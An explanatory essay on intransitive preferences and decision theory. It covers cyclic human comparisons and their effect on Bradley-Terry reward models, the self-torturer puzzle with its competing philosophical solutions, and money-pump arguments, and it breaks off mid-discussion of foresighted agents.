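# Intransitive preferences and incremental choices in AI decision-making and reward learning

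## Preferences, utility functions and learned rewards

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, usually assumes that the agent can rank them from best to worst and takes the best one available. Machine learning uses a numerical version of this idea, in which developers train language models to raise a score that is supposed to represent what people prefer. Two patterns of choice fit these assumptions poorly.

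One is the cycle. Someone compares three chatbot answers to the same question, two at a time. She prefers A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is much shorter. None is best, since for each answer she prefers one of the others.

The other pattern appears over a series of small steps. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a man who means to buy the simplest version of a compact car for $2,089. Power steering would bring the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference relative to the price of the car, so he agrees. He agrees to a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 for the same reason, and keeps adding accessories until the car costs $2,593. He may then notice that he is unwilling to spend $504 on all the extras together, although each one seemed worth its price.

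The two patterns are closely related. If the buyer prefers each version of the car to the one before it, but prefers the plain car to the last version, his preferences also form a cycle, though a long one. The difference is that nobody asks him to compare the last version with the plain car. Tversky remarked that a person who has chosen y over x and then z over y normally feels committed to z and may never compare it with x, which by then is often no longer for sale.

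### Orderings and numbers

An agent prefers A to B if it ranks A above B, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them exactly equal. Economists usually define both using a single relation, "at least as good as". The agent is indifferent if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, and it prefers A if only the first of these holds.

Completeness is the condition that any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. It can easily fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from indifference, because if she were exactly indifferent, any small bonus on one side would decide her choice, and here it probably would not.

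Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The full condition places the same requirement on "at least as good as", so it also covers indifference. Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, violate transitivity. Whether they make the agent irrational is a separate dispute, largely about the money pump, a series of trades that the agent welcomes individually but that together leave it with what it had at the start, minus some money.

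A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred of any two options has the higher number, and options between which the agent is indifferent have the same number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Both properties are necessary because preferences that match a set of numbers share the properties of the numbers' ordering. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if u(A) is larger than u(B) and u(B) is larger than u(C), then u(A) is larger than u(C).

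For the other half, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the agent prefers A to B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is at least as high as B's. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A's count is higher. Three options ranked without ties get 3, 2 and 1.

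The same recipe assigns 2 to each of the three answers in the cycle, because each is at least as good as itself and one other. Equal numbers mean indifference, but the reader has three strict preferences. No other numbers would work, because u(A) would have to be larger than u(B), u(B) larger than u(C), and u(C) larger than u(A).

### How cycles arise

The most familiar source is a choice that depends on several criteria, which the chooser applies pair by pair. Tversky imagined an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer goes by the score only when the gap is more than 3 points, and otherwise takes the more experienced applicant. Some figures that fit the story:

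| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y differ by only 3 points in intelligence, which the employer ignores, so X wins on experience. Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 6 points, which is enough for Z to win on intelligence. The employer therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each decision looks sensible on its own, but the deciding criterion changes from one pair to the next. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, attributes cycles in human comparisons to the same cause.

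Preferences can be intransitive even without a rule like the employer's 3-point threshold, which discards information. Tversky considered a chooser who ignores no differences. For each criterion, she takes the difference between the two options, converts it into an advantage using an increasing function, and adds up the advantages. He proved that with three or more criteria, her preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every function is a straight line. With two criteria, the functions can be curved, but they must have the same shape, apart from a change of units.

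Preferences can also cycle without a threshold. Suppose the advantage from intelligence grows with the square of the gap between two applicants, while the advantage from experience is proportional to the gap. Applicant B is one unit more intelligent than A and has 1.5 units less experience, and C differs from B in the same way. A is preferred to B, and B to C, because experience outweighs intelligence by 1.5 to 1. But C is preferred to A, because intelligence outweighs experience by 4 to 3 when the gaps are twice as large.

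Differences too small to notice can break transitivity even when there is only one criterion. Someone who likes sweet coffee cannot taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, and is indifferent within each pair. But he can taste the difference between 7 and 9, and prefers 9. Luce (1956) argued in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that transitive indifference, which standard theory assumes, would require people to detect every difference in utility, however small, and that they do not.

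The coffee drinker can still have an ordinary underlying utility function. Suppose utility equals the grams of sugar, and he prefers one cup to another only if its utility is more than 1 higher. He then prefers 9 grams to 7, but has no preference between 8 and either of them. His strict preferences don't form a cycle until some other consideration breaks these ties. If each gram less makes the cup a cent cheaper, he takes 8 grams over 9 and 7 over 8, since each switch saves a cent and he can't taste the difference. But he takes 9 over 7, because he can taste that difference and it is worth the extra two cents to him. The car buyer's accessories work in much the same way, with the roles of money and benefit reversed.

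Cycles can also come from pooling several rankings. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on training language models directly from pairwise preferences, points out that the average preference of a group can be intransitive even when every member's preferences are transitive. The section on annotators works through an example.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

*The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for such a poem, but people can tell which of two they like better. The method collects these judgments and uses them to train a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons to give each output or action a score. Another system then learns to produce outputs or actions that score higher.

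Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out the usual recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. For each comparison in the dataset, the network scores the prompt together with the answer that the person chose, and then the prompt together with the answer that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard rule for turning scores into choices, links the two scores to a probability:

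$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Only their difference matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The training loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives the person's choice. With a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the leading answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

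The formula is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a preference to the chance of its opposite. The log-odds of A over B are $r_A - r_B$. Suppose that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case, so the log-odds are about 1. Under the model, the log-odds of A over C must then be about 2, so A must beat C about 88% of the time.

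This holds whatever people choose when they compare A and C directly. If they choose C 73% of the time, no scores can fit all three comparisons. The score differences around the cycle, $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$, sum to zero for any scores, but the observed log-odds sum to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that for any connected set of comparisons, scores that fit the log-odds exactly exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

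Training continues without warning when the condition fails. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, it produces three equal scores, which predict 50% for every pair and erase three clear preferences. More data of the same kind would not recover them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that the training objective picks out the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preferences, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. When no exact fit exists, the scores therefore depend partly on which pairs somebody happened to collect. They also found that an exact fit is certain when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. A developer can arrange that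 with synthetic data, but an exact fit is not guaranteed for human judgments of arbitrary pairs.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, even if another formula replaces Bradley-Terry. Tversky had already observed that any model is transitive if it gives each option its own value and prefers the higher one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies this point to more recent reward models, including some that rate several qualities separately. These still cannot represent a cycle because they add the ratings into one number before deciding. A network that takes both answers as input and outputs a probability for the pair can represent a cycle, but it needs more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. For example, ranking ten answers takes forty-five comparisons with this network and ten scores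 with a model that scores each answer separately.

Even so, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry forms a useful approximation that often works well in practice. If a dataset has only a few weak cycles, fitting scores to it would lose little information about the preferences.

### When choices are partly random

People do not always choose the same way when they face the same pair of options twice, so one intransitive set of choices among three options may be just a slip. Researchers therefore count A as preferred to B when a person or group chooses A more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires that A be chosen over C at least as often as the higher of the rates for A over B and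 B over C.

Tversky looked for violations of the weak condition with five gambles, whose prizes fell from 5.00 to 4.00 dollars while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, on which a difference of 1/24 is hard to judge. Over twenty repetitions of each pair, one student chose each gamble over the next, favouring the larger prize, between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students in the main experiment violated the condition, five of them by more than chance would plausibly explain. The experiment is good evidence that stable cycles exist in individual people, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Tversky had picked the eight out of eighteen after a preliminary session suggested that they would behave like this.

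The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, neither of which is negative. The model is also stricter than the condition. If A is preferred to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the strong condition allows a rate of 75% for A over C, but the Bradley-Terry formula requires 88%.

A reward model can rank options incorrectly even when the majority preferences in its data contain no cycle. In an example from Xing, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so the majority favors the better option in every pair. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not strong stochastic transitivity. When the three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large win over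 C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

Xing attributes rates like these to attention. A rate near 50% can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to see, such as a subtle factual error in fluent prose. The formula converts both into a small difference in score. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, Xing found that the sums of log-odds around cycles differ from zero by more than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention to perfectly transitive values can produce the same pattern, so this result alone does not show that the voters' values are cyclic.

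## The self-torturer, who accepts every step and rejects the result

Tversky's car buyer never compares the finished car with the plain one. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described someone who knows the whole series of steps in advance and can compare any two points in it, but still seems to have good reason to take every step.

### Quinn's case

A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he either leaves the dial where it is or moves it up by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000. He can never turn it back down. Before each decision he may try out and compare the settings, after which the dial returns to its previous position.

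The increases in current are so small that the self-torturer cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can feel it between settings that are far apart, and the highest settings are agonising. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that the current runs for the rest of his life, so the pain could ruin that life without being extreme at any moment. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and would gladly return all of it to get back to 0.

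He therefore prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. These 1,001 preferences form a cycle. If his preferences were transitive, the first thousand would imply that he prefers 1,000 to 0.

Quinn thought each of these preferences reasonable. Every step brings a large sum and no loss the man can feel, and few people would accept a life of agony for any fortune. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* (2018), lists the assumptions behind the case: the man can stop whenever he decides to, knows all the relevant facts, and always does what he ought to do. His trouble therefore doesn't come from weakness or ignorance. His preferences also stay the same throughout, unlike Gandhi's in a later example, where pills change what he wants. Quinn wanted to know how the man should act on the preferences he has,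 so telling him to get better ones would not answer the question.

The self-torturer case is science fiction, but the pattern is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites Quinn's everyday example, in which one more bite of food gives pleasure without visibly changing anyone's figure, but very many bites do visibly change it.

### Can neighbouring settings all feel the same?

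Some philosophers deny that the cycle is real. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same, and that a self-torturer who took the differences into account would not have these preferences.

Comparing two neighbouring settings with a third can reveal a hidden difference between them. If the man cannot tell 0 from 10 but can tell 0 from 11, then 10 and 11 differ in how they compare with 0, even if he cannot tell them apart side by side. Quinn suspected that still smaller increments would escape this test too. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), defend the man's preferences as reasonable but show that Quinn was wrong about this. If no third setting ever separated two neighbours, 0 would compare with 2 exactly as it does with 1. Since he cannot tell 0 from 1, he could not tell it from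 2 or, by the same reasoning, from 3 or even 1,000. But he can tell 0 from 1,000, so a third setting must separate at least one pair of neighbours.

Records of reported pain lead to the same conclusion. Building on Arntzenius and McCarthy, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, imagine that the self-torturer visits each setting many times and writes down how it feels (no discomfort, mild pain or great pain). The same setting may feel different on different occasions, so his records show how often he gives each report at each setting. These frequencies are very different at 0 and at 1,000, so they must change somewhere in between, however small the steps.

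In their example, the self-torturer feels no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11, and slight discomfort otherwise. The difference is only one percentage point, but the device stays on for life, so over forty years it adds up to 146 days of slight discomfort. Accepting this for $10,000 is an ordinary trade-off, and he might well accept it at setting 10 but refuse a similar change at a much more painful setting.

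Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain how adjacent settings could seem identical even if they differ. What the self-torturer feels at one setting may depend on the setting he was at just before. If he switches back and forth between 750 and 751, he might report "very great pain" exactly half the time at both, but if he comes to each directly from 0, he might report it 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751. Or his memory may blend one sensation into the next. They compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, the reading almost never changes, but at some step it goes from 0 to 1.

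Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that such records capture what the self-torturer cares about. He may care only about how he feels right now, and that he would use other words on other occasions does not make him feel any different now. This reply seems weak for a choice that fixes the rest of his life, because each of those 146 days will be "right now" when it comes.

### A model with a best setting

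If each step may carry a small cost, an ordinary utility function can fit nearly everything in the story. Suppose that stopping at setting $n$ has the value

$$V(n) = n - \frac{n^2}{800}$$

in units of one $10,000 payment. The first term is the money. The second is the lifetime cost of the pain, which grows faster as the dial goes up. Moving from $n$ to $n+1$ then changes the value by $1 - (2n+1)/800$, which is positive up to the step from 399 to 400 and negative from then on.

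| Setting | Money (payments) | Cost of pain (payments) | Value (payments) | Net effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +$9,987.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 50 | 150 | +$4,987.50 |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 | −$12.50 |
| 600 | 600 | 450 | 150 | −$5,012.50 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 | −$10,012.50 |
| 900 | 900 | 1,012.5 | −112.5 | −$12,512.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | −250 | none |

The best setting is 400, where he is the equivalent of $2 million better off than at the start. At 800 he is only as well off as he was at the start. At 1,000 he would give back all $10 million and pay up to $2.5 million more to return to 0.

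The step from 400 to 401 pays him $10,000 and adds pain as bad for him as losing $10,012.50. Spread over forty years, that pain is equivalent to losing about 69 cents a day, so it is not surprising that he doesn't notice it. Even the last step adds pain equivalent to losing only about $1.71 a day, which he could easily overlook beside the pain he is already in. If he counts the money in full each time and the extra pain as zero, he will take all thousand steps. The 600 steps after setting 400 leave him with a net loss equivalent to $4.5 million.

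Voorhoeve and Binmore regard this kind of neglect as a shortcut people use to simplify hard choices, the same one that led Tversky's employer to ignore small gaps in test scores. The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, but it fails over a long series of small steps.

They propose that the self-torturer compare every setting with the same baseline, setting 0. For each setting, he asks how much money he would need at 0 to be as well off as he would be at that setting. He takes the settings in an order that never puts two similar ones next to each other, so the shortcut doesn't apply. In their example, he would need $60,000 at 0 to match setting 11, but would pay $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749, so 11 ranks above 749. Since each setting gets one number, the ranking has to be transitive. On the curve above, 400 would get the highest price, $2 million. He should then repeat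 the comparisons from another baseline, such as 1,000, and where the two rankings differ, decide which of his judgments he trusts more.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, makes the same defence of orthodox theory with a comparison from economics. If a little pollution brings society a net benefit and a lot brings a net loss, then at some level the next unit starts to do more harm than good, even if nobody can identify that unit. Economists do not conclude that society's preferences are cyclic. The exact shape of the net-benefit curve does not matter much to the argument. In Budolfson's version, the harm from pain rises evenly, and the curve turns down because each further $10,000 means less to a man who is already rich.

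A drawback of this model is that it leaves out half of what made the case puzzling. The man still dislikes setting 1,000, but he no longer has good reason to prefer each setting to the one below it.

### The defence of the cycle

Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the puzzle does not need imperceptible steps. It seems just as reasonable to accept a large sum for a barely perceptible increase in pain while refusing any sum for a lifetime of agony. Their main argument uses the example of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer might stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection, with no more to follow, that will worsen his pain by an amount he cannot detect. Surely Barry may accept. Tenenbaum and Raffman call the general principle Non-Segmentation: a rational self-torturer must stop somewhere before the end of the series, but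 may accept any one of its steps if it comes alone. In orthodox theory, a step has the same value whether or not others follow, so if the self-torturer should refuse a step at that setting, Barry should refuse the injection too.

In Budolfson's sharper version of the example, someone knows for certain that he is at his best setting and gets a single offer of $10,000 to go one step higher. Many people would still find it reasonable to accept. On the curve, this intuition seems to carry little weight, because accepting at 400 is a mistake of only $12.50, and intuitions are not that precise. A single offer at 900 is a better test. In the model, accepting there is a mistake of $12,512.50, but it still seems strange to turn down $10,000 to avoid a change that he cannot feel. The orthodox answer here requires a real revision of ordinary judgment.

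People sometimes accept such revisions. Voorhoeve and Binmore note that when Tversky told his subjects their choices were intransitive, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer is different, because even people who understand the problem do not know which preference to give up. They add that a preference between money and pain does not estimate some further quantity that a shortcut could get wrong. Anyone who calls such a preference mistaken must explain what makes another trade-off correct.

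They also offer a case in which no step is worse than the one before. Suppose that each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Many smokers would accept the risk of the next cigarette but not the risk of a lifetime of smoking. Orthodox theory seems to allow only two policies, smoking at every opportunity or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it absurd to condemn someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits.

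An orthodox theorist can at least say where the smoker goes wrong. Suppose each cigarette carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer, so that 100,000 cigarettes carry a risk of about 63%. Someone who refuses the whole series thinks that a 63% risk outweighs the pleasure of 100,000 cigarettes. If we weigh harms by multiplying them by their chances, 100,000 separate risks of 1 in 100,000 count for at least as much as a single risk of 63%, so this person should also think that the risk of one cigarette outweighs its pleasure. The theory is consistent, but it implies that anyone who rejects the habit must also reject a handful of cigarettes, or one short drive with a child out of the car seat.

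### Plans and resolutions

If the cycle is real, the self-torturer has no best setting. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The philosopher Erik Carlson pointed out that a rule against choosing an option when one prefers another would therefore forbid all 1,001 settings. The self-torturer needs some other basis for deciding where to stop.

To compare the proposals, suppose he judges by the curve whenever two settings are at least 50 apart, but always prefers the higher of two adjacent settings. He then prefers 400 to both 350 and 450, and would rather never have started than stop at 900. But he also prefers 401 to 400 and 901 to 900.

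Quinn argued that the self-torturer should make a reasonable plan at the outset and keep to it. If the plan correctly anticipated everything, including his later wish to abandon it, he should still follow it when the time comes. Keeping to an earlier plan despite a present preference against it is called resolute choice. Some philosophers also use it against the money pump, which the next section covers.

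Carlson worked out a way to choose the plan. The man should consider only settings far enough apart to give him clear preferences, such as 0, 50 and 100, and plan to stop at the highest one that he prefers to every lower one in the series. On the curve, that setting is 400, because 450 is worse. At 400 he must then refuse $10,000 that he would like to have. The choice of 400 is also somewhat arbitrary, because a series in steps of 60 would have led him to 420. Carlson advises using the finest series that still gives clear preferences, but that narrows the range without picking out a single setting.

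It is harder to explain why he should not change the plan when he reaches his stopping point. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that he should expect to regret changing it, because if he breaks his resolution at 400, he has little reason to think he will keep any later one, and will slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect this. Suppose a rational person plans to stop at 25, decides at 25 to go one step further, and then stops at 26. She has more money and a level of pain she cannot tell from the one she planned, and it is hard to say what she did wrong.

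White raises a different objection, about a man who makes no plan because he trusts himself to stop in time, and who ends up at 1,000. He has not broken any plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. His main error cannot have been the failure to plan, because another man without a plan might happen to stop at a sensible setting and so avoid that error. So Quinn's principle gives no grounds for criticizing the steps of someone who reaches 900 without ever having made a plan.

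White's solution is that the self-torturer may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. He must stop at 400, since any plan to go higher would have been worse than a plan to stop there. He may still accept a single offer of 800 when the only alternative is 799, because planning to take 800 would then be reasonable.

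The rule tells him to weigh money he already has and pain he can no longer undo, which people usually regard as a fallacy. White defends the rule with the example of a promise to bring home milk. You are excused if the shop on your way closes early. But if you miss it because you went for a beer, you have to walk to the shop that stays open late, because you are responsible for all your choices that evening, not just the last one. Similarly, a self-torturer who moves the dial from 399 to 400 is completing a move from 0 to 400, and he should be able to defend the whole move.

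At 900 the answer is less clear. White's instructions for the self-torturer forbid any further step, but they rest on a general rule that applies only while some reasonable plan is still open, and every plan that reaches 900 was unreasonable. White concedes that it may be impossible to say whether a plan to stop at 998 was more or less unreasonable than a plan to stop at 999, in which case the original plans no longer matter. He allows that the rule could start again from a later date. If the man treats 900 as the new starting point, a plan to reach 950 is clearly worse than a plan to stay, so he should stay.

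### Vague projects and the paradox of the heap

Tenenbaum and Raffman stop looking for a mistaken step. They start from projects such as writing a book, which takes many hours of work, though no particular hour is necessary. At most moments something else would be more pleasant, and a person who always does the more pleasant thing will never finish. They conclude that a person with such a vague project is required to do enough work over the whole period, and is permitted to work on it even when another activity would be better at that moment. Someone who never finishes has acted irrationally, although no choice at any single moment was irrational.

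The self-torturer has two projects of this kind, a life relatively free of pain and a reasonable amount of money. The first permits him to refuse a payment, but the second rules out refusing every payment from the start. At setting 400 he may therefore stop, or go on to 401 and stop there. He does not need to plan his stopping point, just as people who browse the web before writing an important memo usually stop in time without having chosen the minute in advance.

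White objects that permissions like these need limits. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation, and you could finish your article just as well somewhere else. Your writing project does not permit you to stay. An obvious principle explains why: if one option greatly helps an important project, and giving up the other makes no appreciable difference to any project, you must take the first. But taking $10,000 greatly helps the self-torturer's finances, and refusing it makes no appreciable difference to his pain. The same principle would require him to continue all the way to 1,000, and Tenenbaum and Raffman do not offer a better one.

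Their account also has a problem at 900. They say that a project gives a person no permissions once he can no longer achieve it. Someone on his deathbed with a few pages written has no reason to spend his last hours typing. If the pain at 900 has already ruined the self-torturer's hope of a relatively painless life, he seems to lose his permission to refuse the money, and nothing then counts against acting on his preference for the next $10,000. He could adopt a more modest project, such as avoiding the very worst pain, but it is not clear that the account requires him to.

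Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), traces this to a difference between two kinds of desire. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to mark his way. Once it is too late to finish it, he may as well stop carrying stones, because half a cairn is worth nothing to him. The self-torturer's desire for less pain has no such threshold. However much pain he is already in, more is worse, so he should not keep turning the dial after he has gone too far.

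Elson argues that the puzzle is a version of the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. If that were always true, the last five grains of a 10,000-grain heap would still be a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the principle fails at some number of grains, although either nobody can know which number it is or there is no definite fact about it.

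The shepherd faces a practical version of this paradox. One stone fewer will never spoil the cairn, so he can always put off starting, and by nightfall he has nothing. Elson makes the example precise to show that maximising utility does not cause the problem. A cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units. Each stone takes half an hour, in which the shepherd gives up television worth 4 units, and night falls in ten hours. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then build without a break, for a net gain of 140 units. If "cairn" is vague, the right moment to start is vague too, but waiting is still not always better.

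Tenenbaum and Raffman had considered this diagnosis and set it aside in a note, because the self-torturer asks at each setting whether a little more pain is worth a payment, not which pain is the last he can bear. Elson replies that the answer to this question can be vague too. The utility curve then has a range of settings in place of the precise peak in the model above, and it seems incredible that any particular step in that range is the one where pain begins to outweigh money.

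On this view, the man should stop somewhere in the range. If he stops outside it, he could definitely have done better, but there is no definite answer to whether he could have done better than a point inside it. If the range is around 400, he may stop at 400 or a little to either side, and at 900 he should certainly not go on. The exact stopping point is arbitrary, and one of his stated preferences has to be wrong, although no one can say which.

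Elson also admits that he leaves Quinn's original version unsolved. Pain is bad only because of how it feels, so if a step makes no difference to how the man feels, it is hard to see how he could justify refusing $10,000. Comparing neighbouring settings with a third setting reduces this difficulty, because it shows that at least some neighbouring settings must differ in some way. But someone who cares only about direct comparisons could still insist on preferring the higher setting each time.

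### A duty to resolve in time

Portmore accepts all the man's preferences but denies that he must always act on them. Portmore's central premise is that nobody can have an obligation he could fulfil only by responding badly to his reasons. Someone who makes a resolution to resist a temptation he foresees has decisive reason not to reconsider it because of that temptation, unless something relevant has changed. So if the self-torturer has resolved to stop at 400, it is not true that he ought to move to 401, even though he would prefer the result.

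According to Portmore, the self-torturer does not need a resolution at the start. He has to form one only when going further without it would risk taking him past every acceptable setting. On this view, White's man without a plan went wrong when he kept advancing after a resolution had become necessary. At 400, a man who has not yet needed to resolve should take the next step. At 900, a man without a plan must already have neglected his duty, and he may not advance.

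The account is very permissive, because it accepts any stopping point that the man definitely prefers to both 0 and 1,000. On the curve, these include 400, with a value of 200 payments, and 750, with a value of 47. Portmore takes no stand on whether there is a principled way to choose between them.

Portmore also objects that White's rule cannot explain why a man at setting 900, who cares only about money and comfort, should care whether his next step fits a plan he might once have made. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Portmore's own account, on which the man must refuse the step because of a resolution he failed to make at an earlier setting. It is no clearer why he should care about that.

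### Ranking outcomes by category

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou proposed that people judge outcomes in two ways. They prefer one outcome to another, and they also place each outcome in a category, such as terrible, good or fantastic. The self-torturer's preferences among settings form a cycle, but the categories have an ordinary ranking from worst to best. As Budolfson presents the view, the self-torturer must not choose a setting from a lower category when one from a higher category is available.

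If 400 falls in the top category, he may stop there, even though he prefers 401. Andreou calls this showing restraint, and it is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because wherever he stopped, he would prefer some other setting. He may also stop at 401 if it is in the same category. He may not pass up the whole top category and finish at 900. If he does reach 900, the rule is less useful. Both 900 and 901 may be terrible, and his preference for the extra money then seems to settle the choice until he nears a still worse category.

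Andreou's proposal explains why the result matters more than the preferences along the way, without rejecting any of them. But Budolfson points out that an orthodox theorist can use the same categories. If a single curve gives the value of every setting, the theorist can call its best stretch fantastic and its worst terrible. On the curve above, every setting from 200 to 600 has at least three quarters of the highest possible value. The categories therefore do not show that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

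Budolfson also doubts that the self-torturer could use any of this advice at 0. The self-torturer can try out each setting for a while, but he cannot know what it is like to live with that pain for years, or how much a fortune would mean to him in that condition, so he has no idea whether the best stretch starts at 15 or at 300. Budolfson therefore recommends that he keep advancing until he can tell he is past the best setting, and then stop. At 400 he would go on, because he could not yet tell. At 900 he should go no further, and he should have stopped long before.

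This means deliberately going too far with a dial that cannot be turned back. Budolfson compares it to a game with a hidden number between 1 and 1,000. Each day of play earns $10,000 until the number of days played reaches the hidden number, and costs $100 after that. It makes sense to play until the first loss. But a loss in the game is small and immediately obvious, and the self-torturer cannot count on the harm from turning the dial too far being either.

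How much he risks depends on how fast the pain grows. On the curve that peaks at setting 400, going 100 settings too far loses him 12.5 payments out of 200, the same as stopping 100 too early. Elson's own illustrative curve is much steeper and peaks at setting 10, with a value of about 32 units. Stopping at 5 still secures about 21 units, while stopping at 15 leaves almost nothing. If he does not know which kind of curve he is on, he has good reason to stop before he is sure he has reached the peak.

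## The money pump and the exploitation of cyclic preferences

Suppose someone offered to reset the self-torturer's dial from 1,000 to 0 for the whole fortune he had gained by turning it, plus one dollar. He would pay, end up at 0 a dollar poorer than when he began, and have the same reasons as before to start turning the dial, which would make him a money pump. The most common argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they make such a scheme possible.

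### Three trades and a way out

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the first published example of a money pump, which dates from 1955. A university has offered a candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the higher rank pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large. The dean lets him exchange A for C, C for B and B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The candidate ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

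An agent with the same preferences can be exploited with a single small payment. It starts with A. Because it prefers C to A and B to C, it trades A for C and then C for B, both at no charge. The exploiter then offers A in return for B and one cent. If the agent prefers A to B strongly enough to give up a cent, it accepts and ends up with A minus a cent, a loss it could have avoided by never trading.

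This agent treats every trade as if it were the last, but an agent with cyclic preferences need not be so short-sighted. The exploiter may also know which offers are coming when the agent does not, and anyone can lose money to someone better informed. Philosophers who defend the money pump argument therefore assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance.

An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last decision, takes that as given when it considers the decision before, and continues back to the present. If it had B at the third offer, it would pay the cent to get A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus a cent. It prefers C to that, so it would decline, even though it prefers B to C. The first offer is then a choice between ending up with C and ending up with A. The agent prefers C, so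 it trades once, stops and pays nothing.

### Pumps that defeat foresight

The agent escapes because the exploiter gives up after a single refusal. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz considered an exploiter who, if the agent declines an offer, repeats it at the next stage. The exploiter makes exactly three offers, each for the next option in the cycle.

At the last stage, the agent will accept whatever it is offered, because it prefers the new option and no more offers follow. It knows this at the second stage, so there it is choosing between making two more trades and making only one. It accepts, because the extra trade takes it one step further round the cycle and it prefers each step to the one before. At the first stage, it likewise expects to make both later trades, which would leave it with B if it declined the first offer. Because it looks ahead, it accepts that offer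 too and makes all three trades, ending up with A minus a cent, which it prefers to B.

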